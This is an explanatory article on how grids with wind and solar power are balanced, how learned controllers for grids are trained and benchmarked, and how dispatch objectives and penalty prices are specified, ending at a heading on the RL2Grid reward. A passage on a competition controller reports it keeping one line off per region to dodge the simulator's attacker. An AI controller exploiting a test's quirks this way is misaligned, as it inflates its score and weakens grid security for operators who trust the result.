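# Learned controllers for electricity grids with wind and solar power, and how their objectives are specified

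## How a grid with wind and solar power is kept in balance

A learned controller for an electricity grid is a program trained, in a simulator or on recorded data, to choose actions. Older controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Researchers and grid companies are developing learned controllers partly because wind and solar plants have made grids harder to run. Engineers call these plants variable renewables because their available output depends on the weather. What a learned controller does depends on its objective, the quantity its designers set it to maximise or minimise. An objective that seems sensible, such as minimising emissions, can lead a controller to keep a power plant off when the grid needs it. This section describes how operators balance a grid today, mostly without machine learning, to show how that can happen.

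### Frequency, inertia and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so the power consumers use has to come at the same moment from a power plant, a battery or a neighbouring grid. Large grids run on alternating current, whose frequency is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators in gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants are synchronous machines, which turn in step with this frequency and with each other. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. Operators can therefore use the frequency to tell whether supply matches demand across a whole country.

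How fast the frequency moves depends on inertia. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Reported Metrics Annex* (2026), a performance report by Britain's National Energy System Operator, defines it as the system's resistance to changes in its rotational speed, and lists large gas plants as the main source. In the first moments after a plant fails, the frequency changes at a rate of roughly

df/dt = −ΔP · f₀ / (2E)

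where ΔP is the lost power, f₀ the normal frequency and E the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a 1,000 MW plant fails on a 50 Hz grid whose machines store 150,000 megawatt-seconds. The frequency then falls by about 0.17 Hz per second and, if nothing responds, is 0.3 Hz too low in under two seconds. With half the inertia it gets there in under one. For comparison, NESO reports every case in which the frequency strays more than 0.3 Hz from 50 for longer than a minute, and in March 2026 it had none.

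Voltage, the electrical pressure at a given point in the network, can be too high in one region and normal in the next. Losing control of it can bring down a grid, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Operators control voltage with reactive power, which builds up and releases the electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors without delivering any net energy. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so the plant that supplies it has to be nearby. In the south-west of Great Britain, the grid operator, NESO, relies on gas plants for this. On nights of low demand, when their energy isn't needed, those plants would otherwise shut down, so NESO pays them to keep running. These payments came to £15.3 million across the country in March 2026.

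### Layers of control, from seconds to a day

The fastest layer is automatic. Within seconds of a drop in frequency, turbine governors open their valves and batteries push power into the grid. This only stops the fall, and some minutes later slower capacity, which operators call reserve, has to take over. Reserve consists of plants or batteries held ready to replace a lost plant or cover a forecast error. It can be spare room on a running plant or a unit that starts quickly. Reserve costs money even when nothing goes wrong, so a careless cost calculation can easily remove it.

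Every few minutes a computer program recalculates how much each running plant should produce. In California's market the shortest interval is five minutes. This is economic dispatch, and in its simplest form it is an optimisation problem:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ

subject to

- Σᵢ pᵢ = D (power balance)
- Lᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every plant i (plant limits)
- −Fₖ ≤ fₖ(p) ≤ Fₖ for every line k (line limits)

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour, and D is total demand, ignoring losses. Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the least and the most the plant can produce while running. The function fₖ(p) gives the flow that a set of outputs causes on line k, and Fₖ is the most the line may carry. For a wind farm, Uᵢ is the most the wind allows at that moment. Real dispatch programs have many more terms, and they usually allow some limits to be violated at a high penalty price so that the problem always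 has a solution.

Dispatch can only use plants that are already on or can start quickly. A large thermal plant may need hours to start, and once running it has a minimum output and often a minimum running time. Operators therefore decide a day ahead which plants will be on, a step called unit commitment. Each plant gets a variable uᵢ that equals 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The plant limits become uᵢLᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ uᵢUᵢ. The program also includes start-up costs and requires the running plants to keep enough spare capacity, Σᵢ(uᵢUᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ R, where R is the reserve the operator wants.

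Mistakes in commitment are harder to undo than mistakes in dispatch. If a slow-starting plant is off at noon and the grid turns out to need it at six, a five-minute dispatch program cannot start it in time. Withheld generation is capacity of any kind that stays off or turned down when the grid needs its energy or reserve. The cause can be a fault, an owner trying to raise prices, or a program with the wrong objective.

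The N−1 rule applies to all these layers. It requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component, whether a plant, a line or a transformer. Reserve therefore has to cover at least the largest single plant or import that could fail, and operators load lines well below what they could physically carry.

In an invented example, a windy northern region has 1,000 MW of wind power available and uses 200 MW itself. Two parallel lines, each able to carry 500 MW, connect it to a southern region that uses 900 MW and has gas plants. Together the lines could easily carry the 800 MW surplus, but if one failed, all 800 MW would shift to the other and overload it. The operator must therefore limit the total flow to 500 MW, which leaves room for only 700 MW of wind power. Gas plants in the south must then produce 400 MW instead of the 100 MW needed without the limit. Guarding against a line failure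 thus replaces 300 MW of wind power with gas, even though on most days neither line fails.

### What wind and solar power change

Forecasts matter more than they used to. Over the year to March 2026, NESO's day-ahead forecast of demand was off by 682 MW on average, compared with a five-year average of 628 MW. In March the average error was 985 MW. The largest contribution came from errors in the solar forecast. Solar output affects the demand forecast because small installations on local networks reduce what the national grid has to supply, so cloud cover looks to the operator like a rise in consumption. Reserve has to cover these errors as well as failed plants.

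Solar power also makes demand on the other plants rise steeply at the end of the day. Operators watch net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On the afternoon of 16 March 2026, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which serves about 80% of the state's demand, recorded its steepest three-hour rise in net load, or ramp, so far. It was about 24,600 MW, nearly half of the highest demand CAISO has ever met (*Key Statistics*, 2026). In a keynote presentation on the operator's outlook to 2040, Rothleder (2026) showed a ramp of about 68,000 MW, with net load falling to around minus 54,000 MW at its lowest. Those figures exclude the effects of charging batteries and turning down plants, so they show how much balancing is needed, not what is expected to happen on the grid. Batteries already provide a good part of this balancing, and CAISO had 17,125 MW of them in August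 2026.

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add little inertia unless designers program them to imitate a spinning machine. On a sunny or windy day they also push gas plants out of the market, which removes the inertia and voltage support those plants provide. According to NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026), the operator had to pay more synchronous units to run for voltage because of higher renewable output, especially from small solar installations. It also spent more on inertia than in May.

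The most expensive change, at least in Britain, is congestion. The best wind sites are often far from cities, and the lines between them reach capacity. In March 2026 NESO put the cost of actions to keep lines within their thermal limits at £287.5 million, while inertia cost £0.4 million. Scotland accounted for 76% of the cost of all network constraints. The most expensive day of the financial year was 12 March, at about £24.8 million, when strong wind coincided with many line outages in Scotland. A week later, on the least windy day of the month, balancing cost about £2.5 million.

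### Curtailment, redispatch and load shedding

News reports sometimes confuse curtailment, redispatch and load shedding, three actions that grid operators take. Curtailment is ordering a wind or solar plant to produce less than it could. Redispatch is changing the planned output of power plants, of any type, to relieve a network limit or restore balance. A single action can be both. In the invented grid, turning the wind down by 300 MW and the gas up by 300 MW is one redispatch, and the wind reduction is also curtailment. Curtailment costs money and usually causes some extra emissions, but consumers keep their power. Load shedding, by contrast, deliberately disconnects consumers to save the rest of the grid. Relays do this automatically if the frequency falls far enough, starting at 48.8 Hz in Britain.

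Germany, California and Britain publish detailed curtailment figures. The German figures come from *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), by the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator. California's figures are monthly totals, and its 2025 row is the sum of those in the year-end issue of CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2026).

| Grid and period | Curtailed | For scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
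| Germany, 2025 | 9,379 GWh | 3.5% of renewable generation |
| California, 2025 | 3,766 GWh | about 1.6% of demand served |
| California, January to July 2026 | 4,794 GWh | 27% more than in all of 2025 |
| Great Britain, March 2026 | 1,473 GWh, wind only | about 17% of what the wind farms could have produced |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The British row covers only one month, the most expensive of its financial year, and its percentage is curtailed wind divided by the sum of curtailed wind and the 7.1 TWh that wind farms delivered. For the whole of 2025, IET's *Record wasted wind power in 2025 could have powered every home* gives an estimate by the analysis firm Montel EnAppSys of just over 10 TWh of curtailed wind in Great Britain, up 22% on 2024.

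Germany's total curtailment hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but solar curtailment nearly doubled, to 2,704 GWh, while offshore wind curtailment fell by about 27%. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the overall share curtailed was around 3% in that quarter. Redispatch also involves raising output elsewhere to make up for the reductions behind congested lines. According to the same regulator's figures for 2025, network operators had gas plants produce an extra 4,143 GWh and hard coal plants an extra 3,144 GWh for this purpose. Congestion management cost about €3.1 billion that year, including €433 million in compensation to the owners of curtailed renewable plants.

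CAISO (2025) classed about 80% of the energy curtailed in California from January to May 2025 as local, which congestion causes, and about 20% as system-wide, which oversupply causes. The popular explanation, that there is too much sun at noon, therefore applies only to the smaller share. The cause affects which remedies work, since a battery on the far side of a full line cannot absorb the surplus.

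Most of this curtailment also happens through the dispatch program, without an operator selecting a plant. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) covers the real-time market that California shares with much of the western United States. In that market, 89% of the reduction in wind and solar output in 2025 was economic, meaning that owners had stated the price below which they would rather not produce, and the dispatch program reduced their output accordingly. Special instructions from operators outside the normal market run accounted for less than 1%.

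Curtailment can also be the cheapest option. Suppose the 300 MW surplus in the invented grid occurs for 100 hours a year, which amounts to 30,000 MWh. If gas power costs £80 per MWh, a new line that let the grid use this energy would save £2.4 million a year. If the line costs more than that per year to build and maintain, curtailing is the better choice. When a gas plant must run in the evening and cannot restart quickly, it may also be right to keep it at minimum output through midday and turn some solar down to make room. A solar or wind plant held below its available output can also serve as reserve, because it can increase its output within seconds. In each of these cases the grid either cannot use the missing energy or is using the headroom, so the plants are not withholding generation.

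Lawmakers have begun to treat some curtailment as normal. EWI (2026), the energy economics institute at the University of Cologne, describes a German draft law that would let network operators declare an area capacity-limited for up to ten years if curtailment there exceeded 3% of possible output in the previous year. New plants in such an area could get a faster connection by waiving compensation for redispatch.

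It is harder to say how much curtailment is too much, and some grids curtail far more than 3%. In Australia's main market, owners and operators curtailed 22% of available output from large solar plants in September 2026, down from 26% a year earlier, according to Rystad Energy. *Australia's utility PV curtailment drops to 22% in September* (PV Tech, 2026), which reports these figures, links the improvement to new batteries. A high figure can result from a shortage of lines or storage, low midday prices or, in principle, a badly designed dispatch program, and the percentage alone is not enough to identify the cause.

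### Reinforcement learning and misspecified objectives

Many learned controllers for grids come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results. Chen, Qu and colleagues set out the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*. At each step t, the controller receives the state sₜ, for example the current line flows, plant outputs and forecasts. It chooses an action aₜ, such as raising a plant's output, and receives a number called the reward, r(sₜ, aₜ). The policy, π, is the rule that links states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A controller learns partly by trying poor actions. As Chen and colleagues point out, operators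 generally do not allow badly trained policies on a real grid, so training takes place in simulators or on records of what existing controllers did.

The reward is such a controller's only information about what its designers want, apart from any limits they build in separately. An objective is misspecified if its best solution is not what its designers want. For example, if the dispatch problem leaves out the power-balance constraint and allows every plant to shut down, the cheapest solution is to run nothing. A solver that returns this answer has correctly solved the problem it was given, and a faster or more accurate solver would return the same answer.

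## What learned controllers do on a grid

The harm a misspecified objective can do depends on how the program's output is used. A learned controller outputs actions, such as opening a switch or reducing a plant's generation. Most other kinds of software called AI for the grid do not choose actions.

A forecast predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's solar output, and someone then decides how to act on it. A power-flow solver calculates how much power each line will carry, given what every plant produces and every consumer uses. Operators would like to run it on far more situations than they have time for, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build such networks. They predict what an action would do but don't choose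 which action to take.

Conventional optimisers, such as the economic dispatch program, also select actions, but they solve the whole problem afresh each time. A learned controller does most of its computing in training, so it can then turn a grid state into an action almost at once. However, an engineer cannot check its rule by reading it, because the rule consists of a great many fitted numbers. Language-model assistants produce text, such as a summary of alarms or a draft switching plan. Such an assistant would count as a learned controller if someone let it operate the switches.

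Grid foundation models are a borderline case. Developers train such a model on data from many grids or for several tasks, then adapt it to a particular use. GENCO, described in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*, uses one neural architecture for three tasks: power flow, estimating a grid's present state from measurements, and optimal power flow, which is dispatch with the network's physics included. Optimal power flow produces a list of plant outputs, so GENCO would act as a controller if an operator sent that list straight to the plants. In tests with up to 20 failed components, its solutions violated power conservation about a third as much as solutions from the usual linear approximation. Training it first on 100 pieces of grids halved the data needed to adapt it to a new grid. Handling grid layouts absent from its training data remains an open problem, which matters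 for control because switching actions create new layouts.

### Informing, proposing and acting

Grid software can have three levels of authority. It can inform an operator, for example by marking the lines likely to overload in the next hour. It can propose an action for the operator to accept or reject. Or it can act directly, sending commands that equipment carries out without anyone approving each one. The same neural network could be used at any of these levels. In research papers, "autonomous" often means only that the network acted alone in a simulator, so readers can infer little from the word about the network's authority on a real grid.

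Turbine governors, protective relays and California's dispatch program already act directly on the grid, but they follow rules that engineers wrote. Software without direct control can still cause generation to be withheld. For example, if a forecast of evening demand is too low, the day-ahead program may leave a slow-starting plant off.

Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, suggest introducing learned controllers in stages, beginning with simulation and then shadow mode. In shadow mode, the controller receives live data and chooses actions that nobody carries out, so engineers can compare its choices with the operators'. The researchers developed their benchmark with grid operators and state that controllers trained on it are not directly deployable.

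### Training a controller to switch the network's layout

Lines, plants and consumers meet at substations, where they connect to a metal bar called a busbar. Most of this research uses simulators in which every substation has two busbars. Operators normally run the two as a single point, but they can split the substation by moving some connections to the second busbar. They can also switch a line off. Both actions redirect power without changing how much any plant produces, and they cost almost nothing.

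Suppose two wind farms of 300 MW each feed a substation, and two lines connect the substation to a city. Each line can carry 350 MW. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so it takes two thirds of the power, or 400 MW, and overloads. Curtailing 75 MW of wind would bring line A back to its limit. Splitting the substation so that one wind farm and line A share one busbar, and the other wind farm and line B share another, would put 300 MW on each line without curtailing any wind. The split reduces redundancy, because a fault on line A would then cut off the first wind farm even if line B had spare capacity.

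Choosing a layout is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Seven connections can be assigned to two busbars in 2⁷ ways, or 64 if mirror images are counted once. A single substation with 17 connections has more than 65,000 layouts. Human operators choose among layouts that have worked before, and no known method finds the best layout for a large grid in the time available.

Researchers usually train these controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator built by RTE, the French transmission operator. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) used it to set up a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods.

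1. Developers shorten the list of actions. For RL2Grid they spent 72 hours of computing on sampling switching actions and ranking them by how long the grid survived. At the easiest level, the controller may use only the top 50.
2. The simulator loads synthetic demand and weather and passes the state to the controller. The state includes each line's load as a fraction of its limit, the output of every plant and the current layout.
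3. The controller's neural network gives each action a probability and draws one. At first the draws are close to random.
4. The simulator carries out the action, calculates the flows five minutes later and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long. The power from that line moves to its neighbours, so one poor choice can bring down the grid within a few steps.
5. The controller receives a reward, which in RL2Grid combines survival, line loading and cost. The episode ends after a simulated month, or earlier if demand goes unserved or part of the grid splits off.
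6. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network and the process starts again.

The algorithm in the last step is often PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation. It maximises

E[min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)]

where A, the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than the controller's average in that state. The ratio w is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. A good action has positive A, so training makes it more likely. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, nothing is gained by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update, which stops a few lucky episodes from rewriting the whole policy.

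Learned controllers usually combine a trained neural network with hand-written rules. The most common rule keeps the controller idle until the load on some line passes a threshold, which is 95% of the line's limit in RL2Grid. Another rule restores the grid's original layout, one substation at a time, once every line is back below the threshold.

### Training a controller to set voltage

Voltage control is one of the three applications that Chen and colleagues review, next to frequency regulation and energy management. It differs from layout switching in that most of the actions are continuous and their effects are immediate and local. Along a line in a local network, a plant at the far end raises the voltage there by roughly

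ΔV ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V

where P and Q are the power and reactive power it feeds in, R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and V is the voltage. Take an 11,000-volt line with R and X of 1 ohm each. A solar park feeding in 6 MW raises the voltage at its end by about 545 volts, or 5%. If the park's power electronics absorb 3 megavars of reactive power, the rise drops to about 273 volts.

To train a controller for this, developers simulate the local network and give the controller the measured voltages, solar output and consumption. The controller outputs a reactive power setting for each solar park or battery, and sometimes a position for the slower equipment in transformers. The simulator then recalculates the power flow and returns a reward, typically a penalty for each voltage outside the permitted range plus a smaller one for energy losses. Training adjusts the controller's parameters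 over many thousands of simulated situations, as in the switching task.

Curtailing the solar park from 6 MW to 3 MW would also have cut the voltage rise to 273 volts. If the controller may curtail and the reward counts only voltages, the two solutions score the same, even though curtailing loses solar power. Such a controller also needs data on the state of individual lines. According to NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*, local network operators in many parts of Germany often know very little about this, so they would need more measuring equipment first.

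### Training a controller to schedule batteries, redispatch and curtailment

Here the controller outputs one number for each plant or battery, 69 of them on the 118-substation grid in MARL2GRID-TR. The list of actions no longer explodes with the size of the grid, but time becomes harder to handle. The energy in a battery follows

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η·cₜ·Δt − dₜ·Δt/η

where c is the charging power, d the discharging power, Δt the length of a step and η the efficiency in each direction. Energy used at noon is therefore missing at six. Power plants have a similar memory, because ramp limits restrict how far their output can move between steps.

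At each step, the controller receives the charge of the batteries and the planned output, actual output and ramp limits of the plants. It requests changes, and the simulator checks whether the plants can deliver them while supply still equals demand. In the competition version of the simulator, an impossible request ends the episode. Otherwise the simulator returns a reward, and over many episodes the controller can learn which requests lead to higher rewards hours later.

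Whether a controller learns to save energy for the evening peak depends partly on γ, the number that makes later rewards count for less. With five-minute steps, six hours are 72 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward six hours away counts for about 49% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.05% as much, so a controller would gain almost nothing in training by saving energy for the peak. The designers' choice of γ is therefore part of the objective, even though it looks like a technical setting.

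### Results on the RL2Grid benchmark

RL2Grid has 39 basic tasks, 32 for switching and 7 for redispatch, curtailment and batteries, on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. Engineers from RTE, the German transmission operator 50Hertz and Britain's operator helped design it. All grids have planned maintenance, and the harder ones also have line failures that the controller cannot foresee. The score is the survival rate, the fraction of a simulated month for which the grid keeps running.

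The table gives PPO's average survival rate in the first version of the benchmark. The switching results are for the easiest action list on each grid.

| Grid | Switching, no added rule | Switching, idle while lines are safe | Switching, original layout restored | Redispatch and curtailment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36, with sudden failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
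| 118, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118, with sudden failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the smallest grid, one simple rule nearly solves the task. The rule helped weaker algorithms even more, raising the score of DQN, an older method that estimates the value of each action, from 0.07 to 0.86. On the last grid in the table, PPO kept the power on for a little over a day without the restoring rule and about eight days with it. No algorithm scored above 0.25 on redispatch and curtailment.

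These scores come from standard algorithms, and Marchesini and colleagues stopped every run after 48 hours of computing. The versions with added rules completed fewer training steps in that time. Longer training might have raised some of the scores, but they would have to rise a great deal before a controller lasted a month on the larger grids. Adding explicit safety limits made the task even harder.

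The follow-up benchmark, MARL2GRID-TR, divides the grid among several controllers, much as real operators divide it into zones. In its redispatch task on the 118-substation grid, a single PPO controller scored 0.67 over two years of test data, more than double the 0.29 for doing nothing. That comparison is more useful than one with the earlier score of 0.25, because the reward and the added rules have changed and episodes now last a week instead of a month. Surviving 0.67 of a week is less than five days, while 0.25 of a month is about seven. Switching still failed on this grid.

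Even the idle rule's effect depends on the set-up. On the 14-substation grid, a team of controllers trained with a multi-controller form of PPO scored 0.79 on test data without the rule. With the rule, average survival during training settled at only about 0.2. Marchesini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of practice, because the controllers have to learn switching sequences together and the rule keeps them idle most of the time.

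A separate experiment better shows how much planning adds. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained several controllers to switch a 14-substation grid for up to four weeks. Plain PPO lasted 40% of the time, and PPO with added rules and other refinements lasted 92%. A method modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, did best, at 98%. It uses tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. Without guidance from a learned policy, the search still reached about 90%. The tree search needed around 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for PPO with rules. All the scores are peaks reached during training, so they probably overstate every method's performance somewhat.

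### Search and optimisation in the L2RPN competitions

RTE started the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019 to encourage research on learned controllers. The series is the closest thing to a long comparison between learning and other methods, because teams could enter any method. The results below come from the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025).

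| Competition | Winning method | High places without a learned rule for grid actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Two winners: one purely learned, one learned with its top choices simulated first | None listed |
| 2020, first | Learned switching, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines | None listed |
| 2020, second | Learned shortlist, from which simulation picks the action | Second on the larger grid: simulation of 200 fixed actions |
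| 2021 | Learned shortlist with expert rules and emergency redispatch | Second: simulation of 208 fixed actions |
| 2022 | Tree search with a neural network, plus numerical optimisation of redispatch | Second: exhaustive search plus convex optimisation. Third: simulation of 1,000 randomly selected actions |
| 2023 | Learned switching plus convex optimisation of redispatch | None listed |

Convex optimisation covers problems for which a solver can reliably find the best answer. The 2021 competition also tested whether a controller could call for human help in time, and the runner-up used a neural network only for that task.

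The only winning controller that was purely learned came in the first year, on the smallest grid. According to the survey, it is also the only solution that never simulated an action before taking it. The team that came second in 2022 also tried reinforcement learning, but could not use it to improve on their search and optimisation. Learning remained useful for cutting tens of thousands of possible actions down to a shortlist, and it was part of every winning entry up to 2023. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) similarly reports that successful methods typically restrict the actions in advance, search at decision time or break the task into levels.

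*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry from that year that uses no learned rule. The controller collects promising actions from a library of layouts and from an optimisation program, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest combined cost of overloads, curtailment and redispatch. On a 118-substation grid, it completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios and finished in the competition's top five. It made nearly all of its decisions in less than a second, so it was not at a disadvantage on speed, a common argument for learned controllers.

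Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components. A network that suggested extra actions brought no measurable gain, and one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking. A third, which chose actions directly, got worse with training. They point out that these results apply to the models they tried, not to learning in general.

Used alone, however, an existing optimisation program completed only 70 of 764 further scenarios, compared with 152 for doing nothing and 706 for the full controller. Most of its failures occurred because its solutions included changes that the plants could not deliver. The same program was valuable inside the full controller because a simulation checked each proposed change first.

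Part of the success also depends on how the competition simulates attacks. The simulated attacker skips a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already off, so the controller keeps one such line off in each region whenever loads allow. This cut the attacks across the 764 scenarios from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 679 scenarios without this tactic, so most of its success does not depend on it. On a real grid, however, a storm could still hit a region where a line was already off, and the remaining lines would have less spare capacity to take over from one that failed.

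All these contests probably favour search to some degree. The controller looks ahead with the same physical model that later determines what happens, so its predictions can go wrong only through forecast errors or unexpected failures. A real operator's model has errors of its own. The simulator also handles voltage and the general balance of supply and demand, which are a good part of a real operator's job. A high score is therefore evidence that a controller can relieve overloaded lines, but hardly any evidence that it can run a whole grid.

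### What runs on real grids

PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, in the east of the country, has given the clearest statement from an operator on autonomous control. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), its chief strategy officer, writes, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", and adds that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. PJM already uses HyperQ, an AI tool it deployed with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from companies that want to connect to the grid, for instance by checking their proof of rights to a site. Khan also lists possible uses, such as better forecasts, outage planning and operator training, which would mostly inform people rather than control the grid.

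Other American projects are also a long way from direct control. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that funds AI tools for managing grid operations, studying connections and supporting operators in real time.

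The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI aids for operators in the laboratory's operations centre. The aids could help with tasks such as deciding which lines to shut off during a wildfire, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Because language models can make false statements, the partners want to combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how a grid works. The aids would propose actions, and people would decide whether to take them.

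The most concrete case in Europe is Alliander, a Dutch network operator that has moved 85 of its applications onto Gridscale X, a Siemens software platform. The evidence is Siemens's own announcement, carried in BDC Magazine's *Siemens’ Gridscale X redefines system operations and agentic transmission planning* (2026). Siemens presents the platform as a foundation for autonomous grids, but the AI agents in the announcement are part of a planning product and help engineers study future connections. Siemens does not say in the announcement that they control Alliander's network.

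In a German project aimed more directly at control, the municipal utility Stadtwerk am See and three research institutes worked on prototype AI controllers for local networks. The controllers are intended to prevent congestion, among other tasks, and would have the authority to reduce a plant's output if necessary. The partners used measurements from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen, but they simulated the control. NS Energy describes such work as "just baby steps".

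None of these documents describes a learned controller that switches lines or dispatches power plants on a real grid without human approval. But none comes from a Chinese grid company and few come from European operators, so they do not rule out that such a controller is already in use in China or Europe.

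## How an objective for a grid controller is written down

An objective for a grid controller has to put things as different as fuel, overloaded lines and blackouts on a single scale. Operators of conventional dispatch programs already do this on real grids, and designers of learned controllers face many of the same choices.

### The value of lost load

In its simplest form, economic dispatch requires supply to equal demand exactly. On a bad day no combination of plants can achieve this, so designers add a variable s for unserved demand and put a price V on it:

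minimise Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ + V·s

subject to Σᵢ pᵢ + s = D, s ≥ 0, and the usual plant and line limits

V is the value of lost load, the price of one megawatt-hour of unserved demand. The program now leaves demand unserved only if serving it would cost more than V. Raising the cost of generation has a similar effect to lowering V, so a high enough carbon price could make shedding load look cheaper than running a gas plant.

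The Australian Energy Regulator's *2025 Residential VCR segments* (2025) gives household values of V from A$25.81 to A$57.20 per kilowatt-hour (A$25,810 to A$57,200 per megawatt-hour), depending on where people live. The regulator adjusts its values for inflation every year, most recently raising them by 3.81% (AER, 2025).

The choice of V can decide whether a plant runs. Suppose that starting a gas plant for the evening costs A$200,000 and reduces expected unserved demand by 5 MWh. If V is set to the lowest household value, those 5 MWh are worth about A$129,000, so a program that minimises total cost leaves the plant off. At the highest household value they are worth A$286,000, and the program starts it. Setting V too low can make the program withhold generation even if everything else in it is right.

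V should not be infinite either, because customers pay for every plant that stands by. The Reliability Panel of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) weighs the cost of reliability against what customers would pay for it. The current standard allows 0.002% of demand to go unserved. In the AEMC's review of the standard, *2026 RSSR* (2026), the panel argued against paying the extra cost of continuing to meet that figure. It expected consumers to notice little difference from day to day.

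### Penalty prices and the order in which limits give way

A dispatch program may be unable to serve all demand, secure enough reserve, or avoid overloading a line. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) explains in *Dispatch information* that it considers a program that returns no answer unacceptable. It therefore attaches a penalty price to every limit so that the program can find the next-best solution.

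Each penalty is a multiple of the market price cap, the highest price the spot market can reach. AEMC set the cap at A$23,200 per megawatt-hour for the year from July 2026. The multiple is the penalty factor, and the program calculates

cost of breaking a limit = penalty factor × price cap × megawatts of violation

Most of the factors in the table come from AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024). AEMO issued a newer edition in December 2025, so some may have changed. The factor for minimum system load, a limit for times when rooftop solar leaves little demand for large plants, comes from a notice reproduced in McArdle's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025).

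| Limit | Factor | Penalty per MWh at the current cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum system load | 3 | A$69,600 |
| Reserves for controlling frequency | 4 to 10 | A$92,800 to A$232,000 |
| Heating of lines, secure operation | 30 | A$696,000 |
| Voltage and stability, secure operation | 35 | A$812,000 |
| Supply equal to demand | 150 | A$3.48 million |
| Network limits that protect equipment | 360 | A$8.35 million |
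| Speed at which a plant can change output | 1,155 | A$26.8 million |

The program violates limits with low factors first. It will run short of reserve, then load lines beyond their secure limits, then disconnect consumers, and only then exceed a limit that protects equipment. Heating limits rank just below stability limits because a line usually takes well over five minutes to overheat, which leaves time for the next dispatch run to correct the problem.

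The penalty for failing to serve demand is between 61 and 135 times the AER's household values. AEMO chose its penalty factors to set an order of priority and spaced them far enough apart to preserve that order. AEMO does not intend the penalty for unserved demand as an estimate of the harm. When a solution violates limits, AEMO relaxes those limits and reruns the program to keep the penalties out of market prices, according to its *Policy and process documentation*.

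If a penalty is too low, the program can leave an available plant unused. Suppose the penalty for missing reserve were A$10,000 per megawatt-hour and a battery offered its power at A$15,000. The program would leave the battery idle and run short of reserve. AEMO sets almost all its penalties above the price cap so that the program uses every available resource, however expensive, before it breaks a limit.

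Penalties add up, so several lower-ranked violations can together outweigh a higher-ranked one. The five reserve services that protect against a shortage of power have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, or 37 in total. AEMO set the factor for unserved demand at 150 partly because four plants' worth of these services comes to 148, so the program can go without all five services on four plants before it sheds load. But if shedding one megawatt relieved five stability limits by a megawatt each, the program would shed it, because each limit has a factor of 35 and the total of 175 exceeds 150.

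AEMO took the same care with its own orders to power plants. When the grid is in danger, it can direct a plant to run at a certain level, and this direction has a factor of 755. The plant's owner may have declared a fixed output, with a factor of 380, and a maximum available output, with a factor of 370. The direction outweighs both declarations together, since their factors add up to 750. A factor of 700 would have outweighed each declaration separately, but not both together.

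Even experienced operators do not get all these numbers right in advance. AEMO reserves the right to change factors when the program produces unreasonable results in real time. In December 2025 it used a rule for urgent changes to change two penalty values in the separate market it runs in Western Australia (AEMO, *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*).

### The reward in RL2Grid

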